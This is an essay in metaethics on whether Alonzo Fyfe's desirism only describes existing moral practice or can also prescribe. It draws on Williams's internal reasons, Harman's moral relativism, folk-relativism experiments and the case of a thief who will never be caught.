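# Whether a desire-based morality can prescribe to hypothetical agents or only describe an existing society's morality

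## What a desire-based morality is, and the ways to read it

A desire-based morality is a moral theory on which every moral fact depends on facts about desires. On such a theory, if lying is wrong, it is wrong because of what somebody wants, whether that is the liar, the person who hears the lie, or people in general. The theory does not rely on divine commands or intrinsic value. One detailed modern version is desirism, which the writer Alonzo Fyfe developed on his blog and at first called desire utilitarianism. Desirism evaluates desires by their effect on other desires, and acts by the desires that motivate them.

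Philosophers and bloggers disagree about what a desire-based morality can do. It may only describe the moral practice of people who already have desires, or it may also prescribe what those people should do. The most ambitious claim is that it determines what an agent should want even when that agent is imaginary, idealised or yet to exist. Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, and Luke Muehlhauser, who made a podcast about desirism with Fyfe, raised the question in roughly this form in a 2011 exchange. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides use a few words differently.

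### Desires, ends and means

"Desire" here means more than craving. On the simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of desire, an organism desires p when it is disposed to act to bring p about. This is a little too broad, since it implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. Fyfe also links desire to action, but he defines it as a mental state. In his *Desirism Book* (2016), a serial draft on his blog, a desire is an attitude to a proposition (a sentence that can be true or false), and it moves the agent to make or keep that proposition true.

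His illustration is Alph, the only inhabitant of an imaginary universe, whose single desire is to gather stones. That desire is fulfilled when the proposition "I am gathering stones" is true. Alph desires the activity rather than a pile of stones, so if he runs out of loose stones, he has a reason to scatter the ones he has, because otherwise he cannot gather any more. He would gain nothing from a machine that fed his brain the illusion of gathering, because the proposition would be false while he was inside it.

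A desire is fulfilled, then, when the proposition it is directed at is true. Fulfilment is not a feeling, and the agent need not know about it. Fyfe defends this in the comments under his post *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts* (2012) by offering a parent two options. Either the child will thrive while the parent believes it is suffering, or the child will suffer while the parent believes it is thriving. A parent who cares about the child picks the first. Eli Horowitz, Fyfe's most persistent critic in that thread, rejected the inference because he thought that caring whether something happens is different from its mattering to you after it has happened without your knowledge.

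Alph wants to gather stones for its own sake. He also has reason to avoid a crippling injury, but only because it would stop him from gathering. The Desirism Wiki calls the first kind of value direct and the second instrumental, and it applies the distinction to desires too. For example, a parent wants her child to be safe on the way to school. Her neighbours' desire to drive carefully helps keep the child safe, so it has instrumental value for her, as a pedestrian crossing does, and she has a reason to encourage it.

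She can act on that reason only if her neighbours' desires can change. A malleable desire is one that experience can strengthen, weaken or create, and Fyfe's tools for changing it are praise, condemnation, reward and punishment. In *Answering the Theist's Moral Question* (2009), he argues that morality does not apply to fixed desires. A man whose genes compel him to die for his child, he says, deserves no more praise than a man who falls off a building and lands on the child's attacker. How well these tools work is a question for psychology. Jon Newman, a sympathetic reader of that post, pointed out that people often become more stubborn when someone condemns them.

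### Desirism step by step

Fyfe's 2012 post builds the theory as a chain, and he takes each link to be an ordinary matter of fact:

1. An agent has a desire that P. This is a fact about a brain, on a par with a blood-pressure reading.
2. P is true in some state of affairs S. The agent therefore has a motivating reason to bring S about.
3. Suppose that giving somebody else a desire that Q would help to bring S about. Then the agent has a reason to give that person the desire. This is plain means-end reasoning: whoever wants a car that costs $25,000 has a reason to get $25,000, though perhaps stronger reasons to do other things.
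4. Some desires are malleable. For those, a reason to change what others want is a reason to praise, condemn, reward or punish.
5. People generally have many and strong reasons to promote certain desires, such as a desire to help others in need, and certain aversions, such as aversions to lying, killing, breaking promises and taking the property of others.

In this theory, a good desire is a malleable desire that tends to fulfil other desires, so people generally have reason to promote it. An act is right if a person with good desires would do it, and wrong if such a person would refrain from it. Readers of Fyfe disagree about how to measure "tends to fulfil", and their disagreement becomes apparent when they consider imagined societies.

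Ana leaves her bicycle outside a shop, and Ben, who faces a long walk home, wants it. His desire gives him a reason to take it. Under desirism, whether taking it is wrong depends on how a general aversion to taking other people's property would affect everyone's other desires. If people in the town generally disliked taking others' property for its own sake, Ana would get home, the shopkeeper could put fruit out on the pavement, people would spend less on locks, and Ben's own tools would stay in his shed. The aversion would thwart some desires, including Ben's desire for the bicycle, but nearly everyone who owns something they care about has a reason to want their neighbours to have it. They therefore have a reason to condemn thieves and to thank people who hand in lost wallets, which strengthens the aversion in those who hear it. If all this is right, the aversion is a good desire. A person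 who had it would leave the bicycle alone, so it is wrong for Ben to take it.

It matters that the aversion is an end and not a means, because someone who leaves bicycles alone only to stay out of jail will take one when nobody is looking. A person with the aversion wants "I am taking what is not mine" to be false, and taking the bicycle would make it true whether or not anyone saw.

Nothing in this chain gives Ben a reason, today, to walk. *What Is Desirism?* (2011), an outside observer's sketch of the theory, deals with this gap by treating "Ben ought to leave the bicycle" as short for a claim about the desires that anyone ought to have, which would lead Ben to leave it. A defender of desirism who commented on the sketch added that the theory has no quantity to maximise, and that its supporters dropped the name "desire utilitarianism" because it was misleading. So the theory does not require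 weighing the desires this theft would fulfil against those it would thwart. Joel Marks (2019), in *Beyond the Surf and Spray*, uses the name "desirism" for a different, amoralist view, on which people should drop morality and act on their considered desires.

### What it is to have a reason

The chain depends on what a reason is, and Fyfe takes his definition from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. In Fyfe's wording, a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would serve or further one of their motives.

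Williams was more guarded. In *Internal and external reasons* he offers the condition only "very roughly", and as a necessary one: if the agent has no such motive, it is false that the agent has a reason. He calls the two-way version, with a desire in place of a motive, the sub-Humean model, and rejects it as too simple. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and holds a bottle of petrol that he takes for gin. He wants to drink what is in the bottle, and drinking it would serve that desire, yet he has no reason to drink it, because the desire rests on a false belief. Williams also lets deliberation add and remove desires, and he counts loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction among the agent's motives, as well as desires in the narrow sense. Fyfe's shorter wording is enough for Ben and the bicycle, but the difference begins to matter once the agent has corrected beliefs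 or has thought its desires through.

On either version, the reason belongs to the agent who has the motive. Williams borrows a case from Henry James in which a family insists that young Owen Wingrave has a reason to join the army, though Owen hates everything about military life. This would be an external reason, one that holds whatever the agent's motives are, and Williams finds it very plausible that all claims that such reasons exist are false. Fyfe agrees. Gathering stones has value for Alph, but it gives someone else a reason to help him only if helping would serve a desire of that person's own. Likewise, Ana's wish to ride home does not by itself give Ben a reason to leave her the bicycle.

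That creates a problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) presents as an inconsistency among three claims: people have reasons only where they have desires; an act is wrong for someone only if that person has a reason not to do it; and some acts, such as Hitler's order of genocide, are wrong for anyone, whatever they want. Desirism, as stated above, avoids the inconsistency by rejecting the second claim. It holds that Ben's theft is wrong because of what people generally have reason to promote, whether or not Ben has any reason to refrain. T. M. Scanlon, by contrast, argues in his *Précis of what we owe to each other* that desires almost never provide reasons in the way this approach assumes.

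The dispute rests on the gap between "is" and "ought". David Hume remarked in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how. Many philosophers conclude that no set of purely factual premises entails a moral conclusion. Goals seem to connect the two, since "if you want the car, you ought to save" looks like a fact about means and ends, but one can still ask why anyone ought to have the goal. Horowitz argued against Fyfe that a motivating reason only explains what moves people to act, while "worth pursuing" is a prescription. Fyfe replied later in the same thread that the real world is the world of "is", and that an "ought" with no place in it is a fiction. The steps in Fyfe's chain are mostly unproblematic, and they lead to claims about what people have reason to promote,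 in his sense of "reason". Whether that amounts to an "ought" depends on whether such a reason really counts in favour of an act. The same doubt is the title of a 2015 post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, *Are "Internal Reasons" Normative?* Williams thought his notion of internal reasons concerned the agent's rationality as well as the explanation of what the agent does, so he at least would not have accepted that it leaves out justification.

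### What "descriptive" can mean

On the descriptive reading, a desire-based morality reports or explains how moral judgement works in an existing society. On the prescriptive reading, its statements direct an agent to do or want something. The two readings are harder to separate once we ask what exactly is being described.

One way to describe a society's morality is to report what its members believe. If a society keeps slaves and sees nothing wrong in it, the report would say that its members believe slavery is permissible, and perhaps that a runaway slave does wrong. Descriptive ethics, the empirical study of moral opinion, produces reports like this. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg did something close to it when he asked boys whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife and studied how they reasoned. Such a report is correct if it matches the beliefs, however bad they are.

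Explaining the society's moral practice is a different task. It means showing why people there praise and condemn at all, why they accept "I couldn't help it" as an excuse, and how their praise of obedient slaves and contempt for rebellious ones sustain certain desires. Fyfe claims that desirism succeeds in this way, by making sense of excuses, conflicting obligations and the role of praise and blame in moral language. Such an explanation could be true even if the members of the society rejected it.

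There are also true statements about what reasons people have. People in the slave society, including the slaves, may generally have many and strong reasons to promote an aversion to owning human beings. For Fyfe, whether they have such reasons does not depend on what anyone there thinks, so every slaveholder could be wrong about it. Such a statement is descriptive in the sense that facts about desires and their effects make it true or false, but it may contradict the entire moral opinion of the society it is about.

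A description can also guide action. If you tell a traveller that the last train leaves at ten, you describe a timetable, but if she wants to be home tonight, you also tell her something about what to do. Likewise, on Fyfe's account, "you have strong reasons to condemn slaveholding" is a factual claim, and anyone it is true of already has desires that condemning slaveholding would serve. The question "Is desirism descriptive or prescriptive?" is therefore ambiguous, because someone who calls the theory merely descriptive may mean that it reports opinions, which Fyfe would deny, or that it states facts about reasons, which he would accept.

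How far a statement about reasons can guide a person depends on who she is and what she already wants. The timetable, for example, gives no direction to someone who does not care where she sleeps.

### Four kinds of addressee

Desirism applies most easily to existing people. They have desires, many of them malleable, and any reasons that desirism appeals to are theirs. They also live among other people whose desires they can influence.

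Imagined people have only the desires that whoever invents the example gives them. In a 2009 post, Fyfe claims that, given any population with malleable desires, whether evolved or designed, animal or robot, he can say what is good and bad for it. This claim is conditional, since it concerns what would be good if such a population existed, and nobody receives the advice. We can use an imagined society to test whether the theory's verdicts are believable, but a verdict about that society is not a prescription for people whose desires are different.

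An idealised agent is usually an improved version of a real person, with full information, coherent desires or sound reasoning, and its desires serve as the standard for that person. The Stanford entry on reasons lists several ways to specify the improvement, including freedom from relevant false beliefs, vivid awareness of everything relevant, and faultless deliberation from the motives one already has. Michael Smith expects that all agents improved in this way would end up with the same desires, a claim known as convergence. Richard Joyce replies that the desires they end up with depend on the ones they started with. If Smith is right, one prescription could hold for everyone, whereas on Joyce's view each person has a separate ideal adviser, and the advisers may disagree.

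The makers of a newly created agent decide its first desires before it has any. On Williams's definition, an agent has no reasons until it has desires, so the new agent has no reason to prefer one set of first desires to another. Its makers and the people who will have to live with it do have reasons, because they have desires. Fyfe offers to find good and bad in any population, including designed ones, but he starts from a population that already has desires.

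## The view that the theory only describes an existing moral practice

The case for reading desirism as only a description starts from a reply that Muehlhauser gave Wei Dai in their 2011 exchange. Wei Dai had asked what the theory implies for a superintelligent AI that could change every desire on Earth, including its own. Muehlhauser answered that desirism explains very specific human moral concepts, such as negligence, excuse and *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that criminal law usually requires for conviction. He allowed that one could draw implications for an artificial agent from the theory's foundations, which he did not think were unique to desirism. But he warned that these implications might have little in common with most of what Fyfe talks about.

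Muehlhauser in effect divided desirism into two parts. The foundational part holds that an agent has reasons for action only through its own motives, and it might apply to anything that has motives. The moral part, which includes excuses, obligations and blame, concerns human beings. An AI could have many reasons for action without needing the concept of an excuse.

A theory's purpose does not determine how widely it applies, though. Someone could develop a theory of tides to help sailors and find that it also holds on other planets. Whether the moral part of desirism applies only to practices like ours depends on how its explanations work.

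### Mens rea, negligence and excuse

In *Culpability mens rea or guilty mind* (2012), Fyfe imagines a person who builds a device that controls someone else's body, walks that body to a third person's house and makes it fire a gun. We blame the person who worked the device, not the person whose finger pulled the trigger, so blame depends on the mental states behind an act. To show which mental states matter, Fyfe describes a man who walks into an open garage and leaves with a set of power tools. If the man honestly thought the garage was his own, he has an excuse, but Fyfe thinks this belief matters only because of what it implies about his desires. Nobody expects him to have an aversion to using his own tools, so he could make this mistake and still have the usual aversion to taking other people's property. If he made no such mistake, the act shows that he lacks that aversion, and this missing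 desire is what makes his mind guilty.

Negligence is harder to explain for a theory that judges acts by the desires behind them, because careless people usually mean no harm. Suppose a farmer overloads his trailer with hay to avoid a second trip, and bales fall into traffic and cause a wreck. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised negligence as an objection to James Martineau, who had ranked motives by their intrinsic worth. A careless person's motive, such as wanting to save a trip, can be innocent, so Sidgwick concluded that we condemn the person for the consequences.

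Fyfe answers by varying the story. We would still criticise the farmer if every bale stayed on, just as we criticise a drunk driver who gets home safely. And if the farmer had carried a normal load and a tyre had burst because of a hidden defect, we would not blame him for the wreck. Blame therefore does not depend on whether harm results. By overloading the trailer, the farmer showed that he cared too little about other people to check for an obvious danger. Fyfe also says we should demand more care only until the disadvantages of a slightly stronger aversion to causing harm would outweigh the benefits, since people who investigated every conceivable risk would never get anything done.

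Excuses work the same way. The Desirism Wiki treats an excuse as a claim that blocks the inference from a bad outcome to blame. A driver who runs over a pedestrian says that his brakes failed. If he has not had them inspected in ten years, the excuse fails, because someone who cared enough about pedestrians would have had them checked. The excuse succeeds if he was driving home from an inspection that the mechanic had botched, but not if he chose that mechanic for the low price, knowing the work was unreliable. Each new fact changes our verdict because it changes what we can infer about the driver's desires.

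These are good explanations of why we blame people differently for causing the same harm, and of the questions we ask after an accident. But desirism isn't the only theory that can give them. A theory on which blame is simply a response to indifference towards others would distinguish the farmer from the driver in the same way, without any claim about which desires people have reason to promote. Desirism adds a reason for blaming people at all, which is that condemnation strengthens concern for others in those who hear it.

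This addition depends on facts about human beings. We infer one another's desires from acts because we cannot see them, and what others say about us can change our desires. In a population whose desires were visible to everyone and fixed for life, nobody would need to look for a guilty mind and nobody would gain anything by blaming others, so Fyfe's explanations of these practices would not apply. This supports Muehlhauser's limit better than his remark about the purpose of the theory does.

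Fyfe's defence of desirism also supports this view, because he argues from its success in explaining our moral practice and denies that the theory has to justify our moral prejudices. That success is evidence that desirism is true of practices that include excuses and blame, but not yet evidence about any other kind of agent.

### Saying what a moral word means

Muehlhauser also told Wei Dai that he now preferred to do metaethics without moral words. *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, a later essay by Muehlhauser on LessWrong, explains how. A tree that falls in a forest with nobody to hear it makes a sound if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in somebody's brain. Once we say which we mean, nothing remains to argue about. Muehlhauser's "austere metaethicist" treats moral questions the same way and will not answer one until the questioner defines its terms.

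The neuroscientist Sam Harris asks whether religious totalitarianism or the northern European welfare state is better. By "better" he means whatever tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures, so we can answer his question with evidence. The theologian Bill Craig asks whether we ought to give half our income to charity, and by "ought" he means that a just and loving God approves. Muehlhauser, who thinks there are no gods, replies that this definition does not refer to anything real.

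We can apply the same procedure to desirism. If Ana says that Ben did wrong when he took her bicycle, and by "wrong" she means that a person with good desires, in Fyfe's sense, would not have taken it, she is making a factual claim. Someone else may use "wrong" to mean a breach of local custom and reach a different answer without either of them being mistaken. When a reader later asked Muehlhauser whether he still thought desirism was the best moral theory, he said that it was complicated. He thought desirism fit within his pluralism and was more accurate and useful than many rivals, but less clear than his new way of talking about value.

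Pluralism of this kind does not confine desirism to existing societies. An austere metaethicist who is given Fyfe's definition can use it to say what is wrong on Mars. But that judgement does not by itself give a Martian any reason to care.

Definitions also probably settle less in ethics than in the forest example. Two people arguing over whether to close a slave market could replace their moral words with plain descriptions and agree on every fact, yet one might still want the market closed and the other want it open. Muehlhauser sees part of this problem. He writes that moral words are about what we want and that we often don't know what that is, so he hopes for an "empathic" metaethics that would help a person work out what she meant by "right" from the mental processes behind her question. He admits that nobody knows the details yet. Even with a complete method, each person would learn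 only what he or she wants, and the two might still want opposite things.

### Harman's visitors from space

Muehlhauser lets speakers choose what they mean by "ought". The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975) that one central use of the word already presupposes something about the agent.

Harman imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and care nothing for human life or happiness. The fact that an action would hurt us gives them no reason to avoid it. He thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack us or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would resist them and think of them as terrible enemies. Harman takes the same view of a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. This man is on his way to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt and would laugh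 if we told him that he ought not to.

Harman calls judgements such as "he ought not to do it" and "it was wrong of him" inner judgements, and his relativism covers only these. He is happy to call the killer a criminal, to call the killing wrong, and to say that such killings ought not to happen. His argument about the visitors goes as follows:

1. Whoever says that an agent morally ought to do something implies that the agent has a reason to do it, and endorses that reason.
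2. An agent's reasons come from the agent's own goals, desires or intentions. Rationality alone does not supply them.
3. The visitors have no goal, desire or intention that sparing human beings would serve.
4. So the visitors have no reason to spare us, and anyone who says that they morally ought to spare us implies something false.

Harman writes "ought" as a four-place relation, Ought(A, D, C, M). It means roughly that D is the act that agent A has the best reasons to do, given considerations C and A's motivating attitudes M. We rarely mention M because we take for granted that speaker, listeners and agent share it. Harman gives an exception in which someone says that a Christian ought to turn the other cheek and then proposes to hit back.

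Premise 3 depends partly on the details of the example. Visitors who feared our weapons would have a reason to leave us alone, although not a moral one. In Harman's *Relativism Truth and Testing*, the visitors are Martians whom our weapons cannot hurt, so they lack even that reason. Harman openly assumes premise 2 and postpones defending it. Followers of Kant, who think that reason itself can move an agent, will reject it, but anyone who holds a desire-based view of reasons already accepts it.

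The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 1, and the evidence for it is how certain sentences sound. Harman observes that "it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak. One explanation is that it is an understatement, like calling an arsonist inconsiderate, and an understatement can be true. Harman anticipates this and considers Stalin, another mass murderer, as an admirer might imagine him, dreading the killing of millions but believing that the alternative was worse. It sounds less odd to say that this Stalin ought not to have done it, so Harman concludes that the oddness comes from Hitler's being beyond the reach of our moral considerations and has nothing to do with the size of the crime. But the imagined Stalin also differs from Hitler in facing what he took to be a hard choice, so saying what he ought to have done answers a question that somebody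 might really ask. Nobody needs to ask that question about Hitler, so the example does not rule out understatement as the reason the sentence about him sounds odd.

As the case of Ben's theft showed, desirism rejects premise 1, so Fyfe could say without contradiction that it would be wrong of the visitors to attack. He would have to qualify this, though, because he applies morality only to malleable desires. If nothing we said or did could change what the visitors want, condemning them would be as useless as condemning a flood, and Fyfe's view would be close to Harman's.

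Harman and Fyfe would disagree about visitors who are indifferent to us today but would come to care if we condemned them. On Fyfe's account, we have every reason to start condemning them. Harman notices that people do talk this way, but he regards it as pretence. A speaker may pretend that someone is already sensitive to a moral consideration in order to make that person sensitive to it, and he gives parents' judgements about their own children as an example. On Fyfe's theory, influencing people in this way is the purpose of moral language.

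If Harman is right, one important kind of moral statement cannot apply to an imagined agent whose motives differ enough from ours. This supports the descriptive reading, but less than it first appears to, because he still allows us to say that the visitors' society is unjust, and he neither asserts nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others.

### What students say about distant judges

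Harman suggests using his Martians to test whether someone is intuitively a relativist. *What Is Harman Style Relativism*, a reply to him, objects that he has not specified his relativism well enough for us to tell whether an untrained person agrees with it. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), asked people a simpler question: if two judges disagree about whether an act is wrong, must at least one of them be mistaken?

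Earlier experimenters had found that most people think at least one of two judges who disagree about a moral question must be wrong. Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that the participants had pictured judges much like themselves. In their first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about Horace, who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and Dylan, who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is wrong and a second judge thinks it is permissible. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three second judges. Sam is an ordinary student at the same college. The Mamilon belongs to an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon. The Pentar is an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Students rated the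 statement that at least one judge must be wrong from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

In a later study, 61 students at the College of Charleston answered for all three judges. The mean ratings were:

| Second judge | Baruch, one judge per student | Charleston, all three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Sam, a fellow student | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Mamilon | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Pentar | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The Charleston students kept the difference in their answers even though they saw the cases together. This result is useful because people often drop such a difference when they see the cases together and recognise it as a bias. A sample of 151 students in Singapore showed the same trend more weakly. The identity of the judge explained about 4% of the variation in their answers, compared with 16% at Baruch.

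Two further studies at Duke University checked what the answers meant. The first tested whether students would say of any disagreement that a Mamilon and a classmate could both be right. Mean agreement that at least one must be wrong was 5.5 when they disagreed about whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or in a helicopter, or about whether pasta grows on trees, compared with 3.3 for robbing a charity and breaking a promise to a sick child's mother. The second asked some students whether at least one belief must be incorrect and others whether at least one judge must lack a good reason, to test whether "wrong" had suggested "unreasonable" to them. For the moral cases, the means were 2.9 for "incorrect" and 4.4 for "no good reason", so the students do seem to have distinguished truth from reasonableness.

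Even so, the relativism is mild. A mean of 3.2 is less than a point below the middle of the scale, and the answers varied so much that a good number of students must still have thought that the Pentar or the classmate was wrong. It is also unclear what a Pentar means by "permissible". If a student took it to mean something like "no obstacle to making pentagons", both judges can be right because they are talking about different things, as in Muehlhauser's forest. That student need not be a relativist about what the classmate means by "wrong".

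Later critics, among them Beebe and Pölzler, have suggested that such questions are too flawed to reveal much about what ordinary people think morality is. A more moderate proposal, which builds on work by Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe, is that the questions measure whether people think opposite moral judgements cannot both be true, which is different from believing in moral facts independent of all minds. More recently, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling intolerance*, have kept the 2011 finding but included it in a broader account. They describe people as pluralists, who treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and they list social distance among several features of the context that matter.

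The experiments do not test Harman's claim about his visitors, because the visitors are agents and the Pentar is a judge. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman separates the view that different agents can be subject to different ultimate moral demands from the view that moral judgements refer implicitly to the standards of a speaker or a group. A student might think that the Pentar's opinion of Horace is not mistaken and still think it would be wrong of a Pentar to stab someone. Sarkissian and colleagues did vary the agent once, among 118 Charleston students, by making the killer and the stabber American or Algerian. The change had no overall effect, but it does not test Harman's claim either, since human moral motives can still move an Algerian student.

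The findings are awkward for desirism. Fyfe says that killing a child, as Horace does, is wrong because of what people generally have reason to promote, whatever anyone believes. If so, a Pentar who calls the killing permissible is mistaken, and students should have agreed as firmly in the Pentar's case as in Sam's that one judge must be wrong. A theory defended as an explanation of moral practice also has to explain why they agreed less firmly about the Pentar. Fyfe could answer that a Pentar's "permissible" concerns what Pentars have reason to promote, but he would then have to say whose reasons count each time somebody uses the word.

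### How a practice can criticise itself

The main objection to the descriptive reading is that a description of a society's morality cannot show that the society is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* distinguishes a descriptive sense of "morality", the code that a society or group puts forward, from a normative sense, the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. If desirism only describes the code of a slave society, it implies that owning slaves is permissible there. A reformer who calls slavery wrong would then be mistaken about her own society's morality, when we want to say that she has seen something her neighbours have missed.

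Harman's reply depends on his account of where shared motives come from. He thinks they are intentions to keep an agreement that people have reached tacitly, by adjusting to one another and bargaining. This would explain why most of us think that a doctor must not cut up one patient to save five. Rich and poor both gain if everyone avoids harming others, but a strong duty to help would fall mostly on the rich, so the parties settle for a strict rule against harm and a weaker duty to help.

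An agreement of this sort can be incoherent by its own standards. Harman describes a society with a long tradition of hereditary slavery that everyone accepts, including the slaves. Other parts of the same agreement, together with the facts, imply that nobody should own slaves, but a myth that slaves are less than human hides the conflict. Once the myth is exposed, members can see that slavery violates their own principles. Harman says it could already be true, even relative to the old agreement, that the owners ought to free their slaves. A reformer who says so describes her society's morality more accurately than defenders of slavery do.

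The reply works for that society. Harman then imagines a second one, in which nothing in the agreement counts against slavery. He accepts that we cannot say the owners there ought to free their slaves, though we can still say that the society is unjust. Its members might change their agreement for other reasons, such as the threat of a slave revolt. He also doubts that such a society is likely, because there is something arbitrary about treating people differently depending on whether they were born slave or free, and people try to make their attitudes cohere.

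But by his own account, the pressure toward coherence competes with others, including inertia and people's basic desires. He uses this to explain why our concern for animals is weak and wavering. Avoiding cruelty to people but not to animals is arbitrary, and we largely live with it. Slaveholders could live with the arbitrariness of slavery for just as long, particularly if slavery made them rich.

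In *Sociality and Solitude*, a chapter on LibreTexts, the relativist philosopher David Velleman worries about "moral black holes", ways of life with no distinction that we could recognise as one between right and wrong. He cannot rule them out, but he thinks they are unlikely because human beings everywhere value other people in love, friendship and companionship, and will tend to settle on ways of life that leave room for this. He adds that people must be free to do so without powerful individuals or groups herding them together. Slaves do not have that freedom, so his argument is least reassuring about the societies that most need reform.

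A desirist can criticize slavery even before the owners' principles come into conflict, because on Fyfe's account she can appeal to the reasons that people in that society, including the slaves, already have.

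## The view that the theory prescribes to people who already have desires

Fyfe thinks that pointing to reasons people already have is prescribing to them. In *Answering the Theist's Moral Question*, he holds that anyone who says "you should do this" must be able to name a reason for doing it, and that desires are the only reasons for action. Someone who accurately reports desires can therefore also be prescribing, provided the audience has those desires.

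### From Albert's desire to a moral claim

Fyfe takes moral claims to be objective facts about relations between malleable desires and other desires. Nobody can make them true by believing them, but they could change if people's desires changed. A statement can be objectively true without describing a property inside an object. For example, the Earth's average distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, is a fact about a relation between two bodies, and a rogue planet could change it by throwing the Earth into a wider orbit. Fyfe does not believe in objective values, which he pictures in *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts* as a kind of radiation, "goodons" and "badons" that acts of charity and murder would give off.

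His chain begins with Albert, who wants to be married to Kate. This desire gives Albert a reason to bring about any state of affairs in which they are married. Suppose Kate would accept him if she wanted to live by the sea, where he works. Then Albert has a reason to give her that desire, perhaps by praising the coast whenever he can. He has this reason even if he has better reasons to leave her alone.

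Albert's reason isn't a moral one, because hardly anyone else shares it. Alonzo Fyfe bases morality on desires that nearly everyone has reason to encourage. Fyfe (2018) explains why this is necessary in a reply to Sam Harris, who had tried to derive morality from the fact that some experiences, such as putting a hand on a hot stove, are awful. Fyfe agrees that people who dislike pain ought to keep their hands off the stove. He calls this a practical "ought", which applies only while they have the aversion and only to their own hands. If Albert could spare himself a slight pain by throwing a stranger into a fire, his aversion to pain would count in favour of doing it. Harris concludes that we ought to reduce suffering in general, but Fyfe thinks he reaches this conclusion by shifting the meaning of "we" from each of us separately to all of us together.

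Fyfe himself arrives at morality by adding some facts about living with others: other people dislike pain too, rewards and punishments change desires, and everyone can reward or punish somebody. With the right praise and condemnation, people could give one another an aversion to causing pain, so each person has a practical reason to help spread that aversion. When Fyfe calls a type of act wrong, he means that people generally have practical reasons to promote a universal aversion to it. He describes the moral "ought" as a sub-species of the practical "ought".

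On many matters people have no reason to want everyone to be alike. Fyfe likes the dark meat on a chicken and his wife likes the white, so both get what they want. In a 2017 post on his blog, Atheist Ethicist, he uses this example to explain why so many acts are permissible but not obligatory. In such cases, what a person with good desires would do depends on their other interests.

Fyfe also thinks that people already reason this way, mostly without noticing. In *Why should you adopt desirism?* (2012), he compares desirism to logic, which people use without knowing the names of its rules and use better after studying it. If he is right, people can use the theory to correct their moral judgments by a standard they already apply. For example, people in a town that condemns a harmless habit could discover that they have no reason to condemn it.

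### A thief nobody will catch

Suppose Ben can take Ana's bicycle without anyone ever finding out. Ana will assume she left it somewhere else, and Ben will feel no guilt. Taking it will get him home, and he has no desire that leaving it would serve.

Ana and nearly everyone else in the town have reasons to want Ben to have an aversion to taking other people's property. But on the definition of a reason that Fyfe takes from Williams, their desires give Ben a reason only if serving them would serve one of his own desires, and here it wouldn't.

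Ben has a reason to promote the aversion in other people, since he keeps tools in his shed. But he has no reason to acquire it himself, because he would do best in a town where everyone else had it and he did not. His neighbours could all be in the same position, each with a strong reason to promote the aversion only in others. People generally would still have reason to promote it in everyone, because each person would be surrounded by others who wanted him or her to have it. By Fyfe's definition, then, Ben's theft is wrong. But this only shows that other people have a reason to change Ben. To conclude that Ben has a reason to change himself, we would have to treat what is true of people generally as true of each of them, which is close to the mistake Fyfe found in Harris.

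Actual thieves are rarely in that position. They misjudge the risk, and someone who steals whenever it looks safe will probably get caught eventually. Many people would therefore be better off with a settled aversion to stealing than with a habit of calculating the odds. That gives them a good reason to acquire the aversion, but the reason depends on the chance of detection, which the example removes.

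A reader called Kip put a similar problem to Martin Freedman, a defender of desirism. Group A would lose by considering the desires of Group B, and Group B cannot influence Group A, whether by force or by praise and blame. Kip asked why Group A should consider Group B's desires. In Impartialism's *Why consider others when you don't need to?* (2010), Freedman answered that every moral theory would condemn Group A and that none could make it listen, so the case is no objection to desirism in particular.

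Richard Wein, a commenter on the post, thought this left desirism with a dilemma. Either it implies that people have reasons beyond their own desires, which nobody can justify, or it only tells each person how to get what they want. Kip thought it did more, and he seems right, because it also tells people which desires to encourage in one another. That advice is useful to a town, but Ben can't act on it when he is alone with the bicycle.

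Freedman had a better reply to a narrower worry, that people have no reason to care about those who can't influence them. All of us are powerless at some time, when we are very young, very old or ill, so we have a reason now to encourage others to care about powerless people. Kip accepted this reply, but it would not give Group A a reason to care about a Group B that it could never come to resemble.

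### Obligations before anyone feels them

Fyfe replies to the case of the thief that a moral "ought" concerns what people generally have reason to promote, so it need not match any desire of the person it is about. He had explained this idea in *Obligations towards Children* (2007), after a reader claimed that people who think no external obligation binds them are subjectivists about morality. Fyfe takes "binding" to be a metaphor, since nobody would do wrong if obligations literally held people back. A parent who tells a child "Don't do that; it is wrong" means that the child should have an aversion to the act and that good people do. The parent is not reporting that the child already has this aversion, because a child with a strong enough aversion would not have done it. The obligation already exists, but it restrains the child only after praise and punishment have produced the aversion.

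In the same way, Ben has an obligation that does not yet motivate him. Other people have reason to condemn theft, and if their condemnation works, Ben will later have a reason of his own not to steal bicycles. Since his theft is secret, nobody will condemn him for it, but he may hear them condemn other thieves. The 2017 Atheist Ethicist post allows for this, since it holds that blame can be worthwhile because of its effect on people in general, even if the person blamed never changes.

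But this makes it harder to accept Fyfe's description of the moral "ought" as a kind of practical "ought". The practical "oughts" in his definition apply to the people who praise and blame. For example, "Ana's neighbours ought to condemn theft" guides the neighbours through desires they have. "Ben ought to leave the bicycle", however, is a claim about what a person with good desires would do, and Ben may have no such desires. So desirism does prescribe to people who already have desires, but often to someone other than the person named in the moral claim.

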